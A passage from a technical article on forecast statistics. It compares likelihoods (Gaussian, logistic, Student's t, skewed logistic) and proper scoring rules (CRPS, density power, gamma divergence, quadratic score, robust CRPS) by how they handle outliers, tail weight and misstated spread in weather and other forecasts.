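Coverage at one level can look right by accident, as it does for a Laplace forecast of Gaussian errors. In this case, the CRPS also gives a wider forecast than maximum likelihood, though it usually gives a narrower one.

For standard Gaussian data, the maximum likelihood value of the Laplace scale b is 0.798, which gives the variance of 1.27 found earlier. The CRPS of a Laplace forecast centred on zero is

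$$\mathrm{CRPS}=|y|+b\,e^{-|y|/b}-\tfrac34\,b .$$

Setting the average derivative with respect to b to zero gives the condition

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1+a_i)\,e^{-a_i}=\frac34,\qquad a_i=\frac{|y_i|}{b}.$$

For standard Gaussian data the solution is b = 0.835, with a variance of 1.39. Both fits overstate the true variance of 1, and the CRPS fit overstates it more.

| Stated coverage | Actual coverage, maximum likelihood | Actual coverage, CRPS |
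|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 93.4% | 94.5% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 99.99% |

A forecaster who checked only the 80% interval would accept the maximum likelihood fit. The 50% intervals of both forecasts are too narrow, even though their variances are too large, because a Laplace distribution has more of its probability in the central peak and more of its variance in the tails than the Gaussian data do.

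The order reverses because maximum likelihood gives more weight to the far tails than the CRPS does. If the Laplace model were correct, an error at a times b would have an influence on b of

$$b\,(a-1)\ \text{ under maximum likelihood},\qquad b\,\bigl[3-4(1+a)e^{-a}\bigr]\ \text{ under the CRPS}.$$

Both equal −b at the centre. Between about 0.9 and 3.4 times b, an error widens the forecast more (or narrows it less) under the CRPS, while larger errors widen it more under maximum likelihood. At b = 0.798, about 47% of Gaussian errors fall in the middle range, compared with 37% of Laplace errors, and 0.7% fall beyond it, compared with 3.3%. The extra moderate errors widen the CRPS fit, and the shortage of extreme errors limits how much the maximum likelihood fit widens.

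The same thing happened when a Gaussian was fitted to uniform errors, which have lighter tails. The CRPS gave a variance of 1.23, while maximum likelihood gave the correct value of 1. The assumed tails are therefore usually too light if maximum likelihood gives the larger scale, and too heavy if the CRPS does.

### A likelihood that limits outliers

The fragility described so far belongs to the Gaussian likelihood. Student's t distribution has the density

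$$f(y)\propto\frac1\sigma\Bigl(1+\frac{z^2}{\nu}\Bigr)^{-(\nu+1)/2},$$

where ν is the degrees of freedom. Its log score, apart from a term that does not depend on σ, is

$$\log\sigma+\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\Bigl(1+\frac{z^2}{\nu}\Bigr).$$

Since z changes at the rate −z/σ with σ, the derivative of the score is

$$\frac1\sigma\Bigl(1-\frac{(\nu+1)z^2}{\nu+z^2}\Bigr),$$

and maximum likelihood for σ requires

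$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(\nu+1)\,z_i^2}{\nu+z_i^2}=1 .$$

As ν grows, each term approaches z² and the condition becomes the Gaussian one. For any fixed ν, however, no term can exceed ν + 1, so with ν = 5, five outcomes at the centre are enough to offset an outlier of any size. Under the Gaussian likelihood, offsetting one outcome at z = 6 takes 35 outcomes at the centre.

The condition also has the form of a weighted average of squared errors:

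$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(y_i-\mu)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z_i^2}.$$

The algorithm in McPhee and Tourneret's *Misspecified Parameter Estimation for Heavy-tailed Noise Models* computes the weights from the current estimates, uses them to update the centre and σ, and repeats until the values settle. With ν = 5, the weight is 1 for an error at z = 1, 0.15 at z = 6 and 0.015 at z = 20.

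The logistic distribution is an intermediate case. Maximum likelihood sets its scale so that z tanh(z/2) averages 1, and for large errors this term is close to |z|. An outlier's influence therefore has no limit, but it grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square.

The next table adds one large error to 99 errors spread like a standard Gaussian, and gives the rise in the fitted scale.

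| Fit | One error of 6 | One error of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, maximum likelihood | 16% | 123% |
| Logistic, maximum likelihood | 6.6% | 24% |
| Student's t with ν = 5, maximum likelihood | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Gaussian, CRPS | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Changing the distribution removes most of the sensitivity that leads people to use the CRPS. It also lets the forecast itself allow for large errors, which the CRPS cannot do for a Gaussian forecast.

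In the contaminated-normal example, a large-sample maximum likelihood fit of the Student's t, with ν also estimated, gives σ = 0.89 and ν = 3.4. Its 50%, 90%, 95% and 99% intervals cover 47.7%, 92.2%, 96.3% and 98.2% of outcomes. The Gaussian fitted by the CRPS has coverage closer to nominal at 50% and 90%, but the Student's t is closer at 95% and 99%. The Student's t gives errors larger than 5 a probability of about 1 in 120, which is much closer to the true 1 in 63 than either Gaussian fit. Its variance is 1.94, 12% below the true 2.2. The remaining errors arise because the true distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians, not a Student's t.

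### Which family to choose

The logistic distribution is the simplest replacement for a Gaussian. It has the same number of parameters and only slightly heavier tails. It does little harm if the errors turn out to be Gaussian, since fitting it by maximum likelihood then overstates the variance by about 8%. However, its tail weight is fixed, so it cannot adapt to a station with frequent large errors.

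Student's t can adapt its tail weight, but this requires estimating ν. For temperatures at the central European stations, Gebetsberger and colleagues judged that the logistic distribution provided most of the improvement over the Gaussian, and that Student's t added only a little more on average. When the tails are moderately heavy and the record is limited, a forecaster may reasonably choose the logistic over Student's t.

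Neither family helps if the errors are skewed. Gebetsberger, Stauffer and colleagues (2019), in *Skewed logistic distribution for statistical temperature post-processing in mountainous areas*, suggest that skewness can remain because weather models do not resolve local features such as valley winds. They raised the logistic cumulative distribution function to a power ζ:

$$F(x)=\bigl(1+e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma}\bigr)^{-\zeta}.$$

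A ζ of 1 gives the ordinary logistic, a lower value gives a heavier left tail, and a higher value gives a heavier right tail. They let ζ vary smoothly over the year and tested the forecasts at 27 sites. At the Alpine site they examined in detail, the Gaussian histogram for midnight two days ahead peaked both in the middle and near 0.95, which suggests both skewness and excess width. The skewed logistic scored about as well there as the ordinary logistic, and its largest gain in sharpness was at night.

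A forecaster who fits a symmetric heavy-tailed distribution can mistake skewness for heavy tails on both sides. *Convolution Skew-$t$ Distributions* (2026) describes how a symmetric likelihood partly fits skewed data by moving its centre and thickening both tails. In a simulation in *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, samples of 25 from a strongly skewed distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 gave median estimates of 2.6 for ν and −0.5 for the centre. Before adopting a low ν, the forecaster should check whether the two ends of the PIT histogram have similar heights.

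Extra flexibility does not guarantee better forecasts. The Gaussian is a special case of the skew normal, yet when Taillardat fitted both by the CRPS, the skew normal had the worst average scores of all the corrected forecasts. Mixtures did best in that test. They can have two peaks, which no choice of ν or ζ would produce, so they suit cases where the weather might take one of two courses, such as when a front could arrive either before or after the time being forecast.

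A mixture of two Gaussians with the same centre would also be exactly right for the contaminated-normal example. But mixtures need more parameters, and their likelihood can grow without limit if one component shrinks onto a single observation, so the software has to restrict the scales. McPhee and Tourneret simulated data from such a mixture, with 10% of values from the wider component. The Student's t estimated the scale about as well as the correct mixture in small samples, and less well only in larger ones. For a short record, the simpler Student's t may therefore be good enough, even though it is the wrong model.

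The forecaster can also avoid choosing a family. Quantile regression estimates individual quantiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, each with its own equation. For the quantile at level p, it minimises the distance between the outcome and the estimate, weighted by p when the outcome is above the estimate and by 1 − p when it is below. The fit depends on which side of the estimated quantile an outlier falls, but not on how far away it is. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts* describes having to choose a suitable family as a key drawback of the parametric methods, and quantile regression as the most popular alternative.

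Separately estimated quantiles can cross, so that the estimated 90th percentile falls below the 80th. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (2025) therefore includes a neural network whose design prevents crossing. The greater problem is in the tails, where few outcomes determine the estimate. If the errors are Gaussian, a direct estimate of the 95th percentile needs about 1.9 times as much data as a Gaussian fit to reach the same precision, and the 99.5th percentile needs about 5.5 times as much. With 100 past errors, an estimate of the 99.5th percentile depends on little more than the largest error. Quantile regression therefore suits long records and intervals that do not reach far into the tails.

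The choice of distribution family sometimes matters little. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) compared truncated versions of the logistic, normal and generalised extreme value distributions and found only small differences. If several families give similar histograms and coverage, the forecaster can choose the one that is easiest to fit.

### How well the data determine ν

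The main difficulty with Student's t is that the estimate of ν depends on rare errors. Its precision is easier to judge through 1/ν, which is 0 for a Gaussian and rises as the tails get heavier. *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the information matrix, which determines the large-sample precision. If the true ν is 10 (1/ν = 0.10) and the forecaster also estimates σ, the standard error of the estimated 1/ν is about 0.90/√n.

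With 100 errors, the standard error is 0.09 and an approximate 95% range runs from a Gaussian to a Student's t with ν = 3.6, so we can learn almost nothing about the tail from the record. With 1,000 errors, the range for ν is about 6 to 23. Several years of daily forecasts are therefore enough to distinguish moderately heavy tails from Gaussian ones, but a 40-day training window at one station is too short.

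Simulations with short records show the same problem. *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator* reports that for samples of 25 from a Student's t with ν = 3, the estimates of ν had a median of 3.8 but a mean of 169. The mean was so high because some samples looked Gaussian and produced very large estimates. When the data were Gaussian, more than half the estimates reached the simulation's upper limit of 695.

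A very large estimate of ν does little harm if the errors are nearly Gaussian. For the same σ, the 99% interval of a Student's t with ν = 40 is only 3% wider than with ν = 100. Because the distributions are so similar, it is also hard to tell such values apart from data. In *Bayesian Estimation of the Degrees of Freedom Parameter of the Student-$t$ Distribution* (2021), even 1,000 observations with a true ν of 100 left most of the posterior probability closer to the prior expectation of 5 than to 100. A very large estimate is more harmful when it comes from a short record that happened to contain no large errors, because the forecast then gives future large errors almost no probability.

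Numerical problems add to the uncertainty in ν when a regression has many coefficients. Ng and colleagues found that with 100 observations and a true ν of 2, the optimiser failed in 3.4% of runs with 40 coefficients and in 66.8% with 60. Even a run that finished normally could give an unreliable ν, because the likelihood was nearly flat. A typical weather regression has far fewer coefficients, so the optimiser should rarely fail, but the likelihood can still be flat when the record is short.

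Estimating ν also weakens the protection against outliers. The influence of one error on σ is bounded when ν is fixed, but the condition for estimating ν contains log(1 + z²/ν), which is unbounded, so a very large error can lower both ν and σ indefinitely. *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator* proves this but finds that the influence grows too slowly to matter much in practice. A low ν is a bigger problem for the forecast variance, which equals σ²ν/(ν − 2) for ν above 2, rises steeply as ν approaches 2, and is infinite at 2 or below. A fit with a low ν is therefore a poor basis for the variance of a sum.

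For short records, Ng and colleagues cite long-standing advice to fix ν in advance. A guess that is too low does modest harm. For example, when a Student's t with ν = 5 is fitted to Gaussian errors by maximum likelihood, its 50% interval covers 46.6% of outcomes and its 90% interval covers 91.6%, although its variance is 22% too high. Another option is to estimate a single ν from many stations, with a separate centre and scale for each. Ng and colleagues favour an adjusted likelihood that accounts for the other parameters also being estimated. In their simulations it was much more accurate than ordinary maximum likelihood when the regression had many coefficients, and about as accurate when it had few.

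Pooling works only if the tails are similar. At the Alpine station, Gebetsberger and colleagues found that the tails were heaviest at night and that ν tended to rise slightly at longer lead times. A single ν for all hours would make the tails too light at night and too heavy by day, and the two faults could partly cancel in a pooled histogram. The same problem arises across seasons. The forecaster can let log ν vary with the time of year, as the 2019 study did for the skewness parameter, but each season then has fewer large errors from which to estimate its tail. With a few years of data, the record may support only two or three broad groups, such as winter nights and summer days.

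## Other scoring rules that limit the pull of outliers

The log score and the CRPS are two of the many proper scores that a forecaster can use to fit a distribution. Some of the others limit the influence of an extreme error more tightly than the CRPS does, but they usually lose some efficiency when the errors are Gaussian.

### Why some scores resist outliers

An M-estimator chooses parameters by minimising a sum with one term for each observation. Least squares is a familiar example. Gneiting and Raftery note that fitting by any proper score is also M-estimation, with maximum likelihood as one case. The influence formula used earlier for the CRPS therefore applies to every proper score S:

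$$\mathrm{IF}(y)=-K^{-1}s(y,\theta),\qquad s(y,\theta)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial\theta},$$

where θ stands for the parameters and K is the average second derivative of the score. K does not depend on y, so the influence is bounded exactly when s is.

Dawid and colleagues apply this to a large family of scores whose derivatives have the form

$$s(y,\theta)=\mathrm E_\theta\!\left[w(f(Y))\frac{\partial f(Y)}{\partial\theta}\right]-w(f(y))\,\frac{\partial f(y)}{\partial\theta},$$

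where f is the forecast density and w is a positive function that defines the score. The log score has w(f) = 1/f. Far from the centre of a Gaussian, the derivative of the density is tiny, but the density itself is even smaller, and dividing by it makes s grow with z². If w is constant, there is no division and s stays bounded.

For a location-scale family, the score's derivative is bounded if w stays bounded as the density approaches zero and if the density, its slope and the slope times the distance from the centre are all bounded. The Gaussian and logistic distributions meet the conditions on the density. The log score fails the condition on w, but its derivative can still be bounded for a heavy-tailed density such as Student's t.

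### Two scores that give no protection

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean m and variance v:

$$\mathrm{DSS}(F,y)=\log v+\frac{(y-m)^2}{v}.$$

For a Gaussian forecast, this score is twice the log score minus a constant, so the fit is the same as maximum likelihood. For other families, fitting by this score also sets a constant forecast variance to the average squared error. A Laplace distribution fitted this way to the contaminated-normal errors has the correct total variance of 2.2, whereas maximum likelihood gave 1.83.

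That makes the score useful to someone who needs the variance of a sum but does not trust the Gaussian shape. However, an outlier's influence on the variance grows with the square of the error for every family, even Student's t. Two shapes with the same mean and variance also get the same score, so the score cannot be used to estimate the degrees of freedom separately from the scale.

The Hyvärinen score uses only the slope and curvature of the log density at the outcome, so a forecaster can calculate it without knowing the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. For a Gaussian it equals (z² − 2)/σ². Choosing σ to minimise the average score again makes σ² equal to the average squared error.

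### The quadratic score

Minus the forecast density at the outcome is not a proper score, but doubling it and adding the integral of the squared density makes it one:

$$\mathrm{QS}(F,y)=-2f(y)+\int f(x)^2\,dx .$$

The integral is large for a concentrated forecast. If the truth is N(0, 1), the forecast that spreads its probability evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 now has an average score of 4.2, while the true distribution has an average of −0.28. The quadratic score favours the forecast with the smallest integrated squared difference from the true density. The CRPS does the same for cumulative distribution functions.

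For the forecast N(0, 1), an outcome at 2 scores 0.174 and an outcome at 6 scores 0.282. Beyond that the score hardly changes, because the density is already almost zero. The condition for a Gaussian's σ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-z_i^2)\,e^{-z_i^2/2}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}.$$

An error at z = 6 adds practically nothing to the sum, but it still counts in n, so it raises σ slightly. One error of 6 added to 99 errors spread like a standard Gaussian raises σ by 0.7%, compared with 2.1% for the CRPS and 16% for maximum likelihood. Errors of about 1.7 standard deviations have the most influence.

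When the errors are a mixture of Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviations s, the left side of the condition has a simple average. In the contaminated-normal example, the condition becomes

$$0.95\Bigl(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\Bigr)^{3/2}+0.05\Bigl(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+25}\Bigr)^{3/2}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt2},$$

which gives σ = 1.03. The 50% interval covers 49.5% of outcomes, the 90% interval 87.9% and the 99% interval 96.3%. These intervals are all slightly narrower than the CRPS ones, and the forecast gives an error larger than 5 a probability of about 1 in 740,000, when the true rate is 1 in 63.

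Limiting the pull of outliers in this way makes the estimates much less precise when the Gaussian is correct. The average squared influence on σ is 0.924σ², compared with 0.5σ² for maximum likelihood, so the efficiency is 54%. A forecaster would need nearly twice as many past errors to estimate σ as precisely as maximum likelihood does. The efficiency for the centre is 65%.

### A path from maximum likelihood to the quadratic score

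Basu and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, introduced a family of scores that connects the two extremes. In the form used for fitting, it is

$$S_\alpha(F,y)=\int f(x)^{1+\alpha}\,dx-\Bigl(1+\frac1\alpha\Bigr)f(y)^\alpha ,\qquad \alpha>0 .$$

At α = 1 this is the quadratic score. As α approaches zero, it approaches the log score, apart from a constant. It is sometimes called the Tsallis score.

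The derivative of f(y)^α is proportional to f(y)^α times the derivative of log f(y). Each observation's contribution to the likelihood equations therefore has weight f(y)^α, with a correction that keeps the estimates right when the model is true. For a Gaussian, an error of z standard deviations has weight exp(−αz²/2) relative to an observation at the centre. At α = 0.2, this relative weight is 0.67 for z = 2 and 0.03 for z = 6.

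The table shows what different values of α do to a Gaussian forecast. The efficiency for the centre is ((1 + 2α)/(1 + α)²)^{3/2}.

| α | σ in the contaminated-normal example | Rise in σ from one error of 6 in 100 | Efficiency for the centre | Efficiency for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | 1.48 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 4.2% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.9% | 96% | 92% |
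| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.3% | 84% | 73% |
| 1 (quadratic score) | 1.03 | 0.7% | 65% | 54% |

Simulations in *The B-Exponential Divergence and its Generalizations with Applications to Parametric Estimation* (2018) agree closely with the formula for the centre, giving efficiencies of 85% at α = 0.5 and 65% at α = 1. The loss of efficiency depends on the model: in *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026), on tests of components under increasing stress, two parameters had efficiencies of 92% and 96% at α = 1.

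Even a small α gives most of the protection. At α = 0.2, the density power fit is more efficient than the CRPS for σ (92% against 81%) and reacts less to an error at z = 6. But an error at about z = 3.3 has an influence of 2.7σ, above the CRPS limit of 2σ, so density power works best when the outliers are well separated from the other errors.

Dawid and colleagues tested the family on samples of 30 from a mixture like the running example, with 5% of values from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10. They calculated 95% confidence regions for the centre and scale of the uncontaminated Gaussian. Regions based on the likelihood contained the true values in only 36% of samples, while adjusted regions based on density power contained them in about 94%, whether α was 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The fitted scale still has a small upward bias, which would matter more in larger samples.

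*Robust inference for nonlinear regression models from the Tsallis score* (2020) shows that, in a regression with Gaussian errors, an extreme outcome has bounded influence on both the coefficients and the error variance.

When σ varies from day to day, density power also gives more weight to days with small σ, because each day's contribution to the equation for log σ contains the factor σ to the power −α. At α = 1, a day with σ = 0.5 counts four times as much as a day with σ = 2 and the same z. At α = 0.2, it counts only 1.3 times as much. The CRPS instead gives more weight to days with large σ.

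Repeated values can cause the fit to fail. If one value makes up more than α/(1 + α)^{3/2} of the data, a Gaussian centred on it can lower the average score without limit by shrinking towards zero width. The threshold is 35% for the quadratic score and 15% at α = 0.2. At α = 0.01, a single observation in a sample of 100 is enough. The software therefore has to start from sensible values and reject solutions with a near-zero σ.

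### How to choose α

A forecaster cannot choose α by comparing average density power scores, because each α defines a different score. The usual method, from Warwick and Jones, estimates the mean squared error of the parameter estimates for each α and picks the α with the smallest error. This requires a pilot estimate, a preliminary robust fit used in place of the true parameters when estimating the bias. *Testing Composite Hypothesis based on the Density Power Divergence* (2014) recommends α = 0.5 for the pilot. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model*, published in November 2026, still chooses α by minimising an estimated mean squared error over a grid from 0 to 1.

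The chosen α can depend heavily on the pilot estimate. Sugasawa and Yonekura (2021), in *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence*, propose a criterion based on the Hyvärinen score that needs no pilot estimate. They tested it on Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, adding 7 to as many as 15% of the observations. The average α it chose rose from 0.09 with no outliers to 0.25 with 15%. Two pilot-based methods chose 0.16 and 0.21 when there were no outliers, which lost some efficiency for no benefit.

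Choosing too small an α was a much worse mistake in this simulation. With 10% outliers, the typical error in the estimated centre was about four times as large at α = 0.1 as under any of the three selection methods. A fixed α of 0.3 came within about 3% of the best result at every level of contamination. On Simon Newcomb's measurements of the speed of light, which contain two clear outliers, the new criterion gave α = 0.09 and an earlier method gave 0.23, but the fitted curves were almost identical.

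These methods aim to recover the parameters of the uncontaminated distribution. If the large errors come from real weather, a forecaster has more reason to choose α by checking the coverage of the required intervals on held-out data.

The control in the reweighting method of Dewaskar and colleagues is easier to interpret, because the user sets the share of the data that the model may misrepresent, say 5%. The algorithm reweights the observations within that limit to bring them closer to the model, refits the model by maximum likelihood, and repeats the two steps.

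### Monsoon rainfall and the gamma distribution

Hazra (2026), in *Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimation for the Gamma Distribution*, applied density power to rainfall totals. The gamma distribution is a common model for rainfall because it is positive and skewed to the right. With shape parameter a and rate parameter b, its mean is a/b and its standard deviation is the mean divided by √a, so a low a means a wide forecast relative to its mean.

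Hazra simulated 1,000 samples of 100 values from a gamma distribution with a = 2 and b = 1, then replaced some values with outliers. The mild outliers were at 9.2, which the true distribution exceeds once in 1,000 draws, and the extreme ones were at 14.2, which it exceeds once in 100,000. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated shape.

| Outliers | Maximum likelihood | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α chosen from the data |
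|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, mild | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.094 | 0.079 |
| 5%, mild | 0.173 | 0.137 | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| 10%, mild | 0.363 | 0.323 | 0.142 | 0.181 |
| 1%, extreme | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| 10%, extreme | 0.815 | 0.643 | 0.104 | 0.222 |

With 1% mild outliers, maximum likelihood had the smallest mean squared error of any method for both the shape and the rate. It did better than on clean data, where its mean squared error for the shape was 0.087. Maximum likelihood tends to overestimate the shape in samples of this size, and the outlier lowered the estimate. This left a bias of about the same size in the other direction, but the estimates varied less between samples. A forecaster with one mildly unusual value in 100 may therefore gain nothing from a robust score.

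Maximum likelihood did much worse with more outliers. At 10% mild outliers, its shape estimate averaged about 1.4 instead of 2, which raises the standard deviation from 71% to 84% of the mean. The automatic choice of α helped considerably but was too conservative when contamination was heavy. This method leaves out each observation in turn and selects the α that minimises the squared gaps between the fitted cumulative probabilities of the ordered observations and evenly spaced values. It resembles checking a PIT histogram for flatness.

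Hazra also fitted total monsoon rainfall for 36 regions of India, using 64 years of data from each. The selected α ranged from 0.13 to 0.50. The estimates of median rainfall ranged from 46 millimetres below the maximum likelihood estimates to 47 millimetres above them, in regions whose medians ranged from about 250 to 3,050 millimetres. Hazra did not test the fits on later monsoons, so the differences do not show which method forecasts better.

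The method suits seasonal totals better than very skewed data. When the shape a is below 1, the gamma density is infinite at zero, so values near zero can get very large weights. At a = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the efficiency is only 9% for the shape and 4% for the rate.

### The gamma divergence

The gamma divergence has no special connection with the gamma distribution. Its name comes from its tuning constant γ. Eguchi (2024), in *Minimum Gamma Divergence for Regression and Classification Problems*, gives the corresponding score as

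$$S_\gamma(F,y)=-\frac1\gamma\,\frac{f(y)^\gamma}{\bigl(\int f(x)^{1+\gamma}\,dx\bigr)^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}} .$$

For a Gaussian with one σ, minimising the average score gives a weighted variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2=(1+\gamma)\,\frac{\sum_i w_i(y_i-\mu)^2}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-\gamma z_i^2/2}.$$

The factor 1 + γ compensates for the reduced weight of ordinary Gaussian tails. A very distant error has almost no weight in either sum, so its influence falls to zero, whereas with density power it still counts towards the number of observations. In the contaminated-normal example, γ = 1 gives σ = 1.01, the closest of any fit here to the uncontaminated value, but the efficiency for σ is only 43%.

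The two methods give nearly the same results when the constant is small. At 0.2, both give σ = 1.06 and an efficiency of 92% for σ. Jones, Hjort and colleagues (2000), in *A comparison of related density-based minimum divergence estimators*, also found that density power and a closely related weighting method performed similarly overall.

Eguchi also warns that results from both divergences depend on how one measures density. Fitting rainfall and fitting its logarithm can therefore give different forecasts, even with equivalent models, whereas maximum likelihood gives the same forecast either way.

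### Two meanings of "robust"

*Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) defines a score as robust if its value stays bounded as the outcome moves away from any given forecast. The quadratic score meets this definition, but the CRPS does not because it grows in proportion to the distance, even though an outlier's influence on the parameters of a Gaussian fitted by the CRPS is bounded.

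Their definition is meant for comparing finished forecasts. In one of their examples, two forecasters predict two quantities, whose outcomes are 0 and 0.5. Forecaster A issues N(0, 0.01²) and N(5, 0.8²), while forecaster B issues N(0, 0.1²) and N(4.9, 0.85²). A is much sharper on the first quantity and both miss the second badly. B still has the better average CRPS, 1.97 against 2.02, because its centre for the second quantity is 0.1 closer to the outcome, which outweighs A's sharpness on the first.

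For fitting, however, only differences between scores on the same data matter. Subtracting |y| from the CRPS changes every forecast's score by the same amount, so the fit and the ranking stay the same. The new score is bounded for any forecast with a finite mean. So the CRPS fails to meet the definition because of |y|, which cannot affect the choice of σ. It does affect the average CRPS a forecaster reports and any percentage improvement calculated from that average.

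Bolin and Wallin's robust CRPS caps every distance at a chosen limit c:

$$\mathrm{rCRPS}(F,y)=\mathrm E\,\min(|X-y|,c)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm E\,\min(|X-X'|,c).$$

The score is proper, never exceeds c and has a closed formula for Gaussian forecasts. In a simulation with 100 spatial observations, adding a large error to one observation made every score more likely to select the wrong model, but the effect was smaller for the robust scores.

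A cap does not always reduce σ. In the contaminated-normal example, c = 2 gives σ = 1.05, but c = 5 gives 1.10, which is higher than the 1.08 from the ordinary CRPS. Errors about as large as c favour a wider forecast, because widening moves some draws closer to the outcome, while the draws that move further away incur no extra penalty.

The cap is also in the units of the data, so a limit of 5°C may suit a five-day forecast but offer little protection for a one-day forecast with σ = 1. Bolin and Wallin point out that c cannot depend on the true scale, which is unknown, and leave open how to build a proper score that adapts to it.

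The table compares the scores for a Gaussian forecast with one σ, assuming that the other errors are Gaussian.

| Score | Largest influence on σ | Influence of a very distant error | Efficiency (centre, σ) | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | No limit | No limit | 100%, 100% | Needs the density |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | No limit | No limit | 100%, 100% | Needs only the mean and variance |
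| CRPS | 2.0σ | 2.0σ | 95%, 81% | Formulas for many families; works on samples |
| Robust CRPS, c = 2σ | 1.8σ | 0.9σ | 81%, 76% | Gaussian formula; works on samples; user sets c |
| Density power, α = 0.2 | 2.7σ | 0.1σ | 96%, 92% | Needs the density and an integral; user sets α |
| Gamma divergence, γ = 0.2 | 2.7σ | 0 | 96%, 92% | Needs the density and an integral; user sets γ |
| Quadratic score | 1.5σ | 0.7σ | 65%, 54% | Needs the density and an integral |

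## What the choice of score costs, and how to judge the finished forecast

Forecasters also use scores to choose between finished forecasts, none of which is exactly right, and different proper scores can rank them differently. When two forecasts have the right shape but one is too narrow and the other too wide by the same factor, the CRPS always favours the narrow one, while the log score usually favours the wide one.

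### Too wide or too narrow by the same factor

Suppose the truth is N(0, 1) and the forecast is N(0, σ²). The expected log score is then higher than the best possible by

$$\log\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12,$$

and the expected CRPS by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^2)}-\sigma-1}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

The table gives these penalties for a forecast with twice or half the right σ, and includes the quadratic score, which compares densities. The scores have different units, so the penalties can only be compared within a row.

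| Score | Cost of doubling σ | Cost of halving σ |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| Quadratic score | 0.066 | 0.133 |

The factor of two in the CRPS row does not depend on the Gaussian shape. Buchweitz and colleagues give a short proof for any distribution with a finite mean. The expected cost of forecasting F when the truth is G is

$$d(F,G)=\int\bigl(F(x)-G(x)\bigr)^2dx .$$

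Swapping F and G leaves this unchanged. Stretching both distributions by a factor σ stretches the horizontal axis and so multiplies the integral by σ. Now write G_σ for the true distribution stretched by σ. Swapping gives d(G_σ, G) = d(G, G_σ), and the pair on the right is the pair G_{1/σ} and G with both stretched by σ. Therefore

$$d(G_\sigma,G)=\sigma\,d(G_{1/\sigma},G),$$

and a forecast that is too wide by a factor σ costs exactly σ times as much as one that is too narrow by the same factor.

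This argument fails for the log score because the Kullback–Leibler divergence changes when the forecast and the truth are swapped. Buchweitz and colleagues use a different proof for particular families. When the error is in the scale, the log score penalizes a forecast that is too wide less than one that is too narrow for the normal, Laplace, exponential, Weibull and gamma distributions. It penalizes the narrow forecast less for the inverse gamma distribution, and both equally for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy.

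The asymmetry is small when the error is small, and matters most when all the candidates are badly wrong. The log score rises by 0.0085 if σ is 10% too large and by 0.0097 if it is too small by the same factor.

The asymmetry does not come from outliers, because the calculation assumes Gaussian errors and a Gaussian forecast. The quadratic score limits an outlier's influence more tightly than the CRPS does, yet it favours the wider of two wrong forecasts. The asymmetry also does not bias a fit when the assumed distribution has the right shape, since each expected score is still lowest at the true σ.

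Narrowing a forecast to improve its CRPS would also be a mistake. Suppose past errors had σ = 1, but future errors are equally likely to have σ = 2 or σ = 0.5, and the forecaster must issue a single Gaussian. The best σ is 1.46 for the log score and 1.15 for the CRPS, so widening the forecast improves both expected scores. The best σ for the quadratic score is 0.86, so narrowing improves that one. Buchweitz and colleagues call such adjustments hedging, and show that whether to widen or narrow depends on the distribution family as well as the score.

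### The asymmetry in real forecasts

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for the effect in the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each American state. They ranked ten leading forecasters by both scores, using forecasts one to four weeks ahead from April 2020 to March 2023. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on the log score than on the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher on the CRPS. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, whose forecasts were narrow, ranked sixth on the log score and second on the CRPS. OliverWyman-Navigator, whose forecasts were wide, ranked fourth on the log score and eighth on the CRPS.

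The same pattern appeared among the leading entries in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, where teams forecast quantiles of retail sales. But rankings like these cannot isolate the asymmetry, because narrow forecasts also do badly on the log score when real errors have heavy tails. In addition, both datasets came as quantiles, which the researchers had to convert into densities to calculate a log score.

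Their test on 30 climate models is closer to the theorem. They compared each model's distribution of monthly maximum summer temperatures between 1950 and 2014 with observations at 3,055 grid points, after correcting the mean. At points where a model's distribution was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average CRPS penalty fell for all 30 models. At points where it was too narrow, they made it too wide, and the average log-score penalty fell for all 30. The modelled and observed distributions had different shapes, so the asymmetry evidently holds under some departure from the theorem's assumptions.

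### Uncertain cases dominate the average CRPS

The factor σ in the proof also affects averages over different days or places. The same relative error worsens the CRPS ten times as much when the scale is ten times as large. Bolin and Wallin illustrate this with two Gaussian quantities whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. Doubling the forecast standard deviation worsens the CRPS by 0.0092 for the first quantity and 0.092 for the second. It worsens the log score by 0.32 for both.

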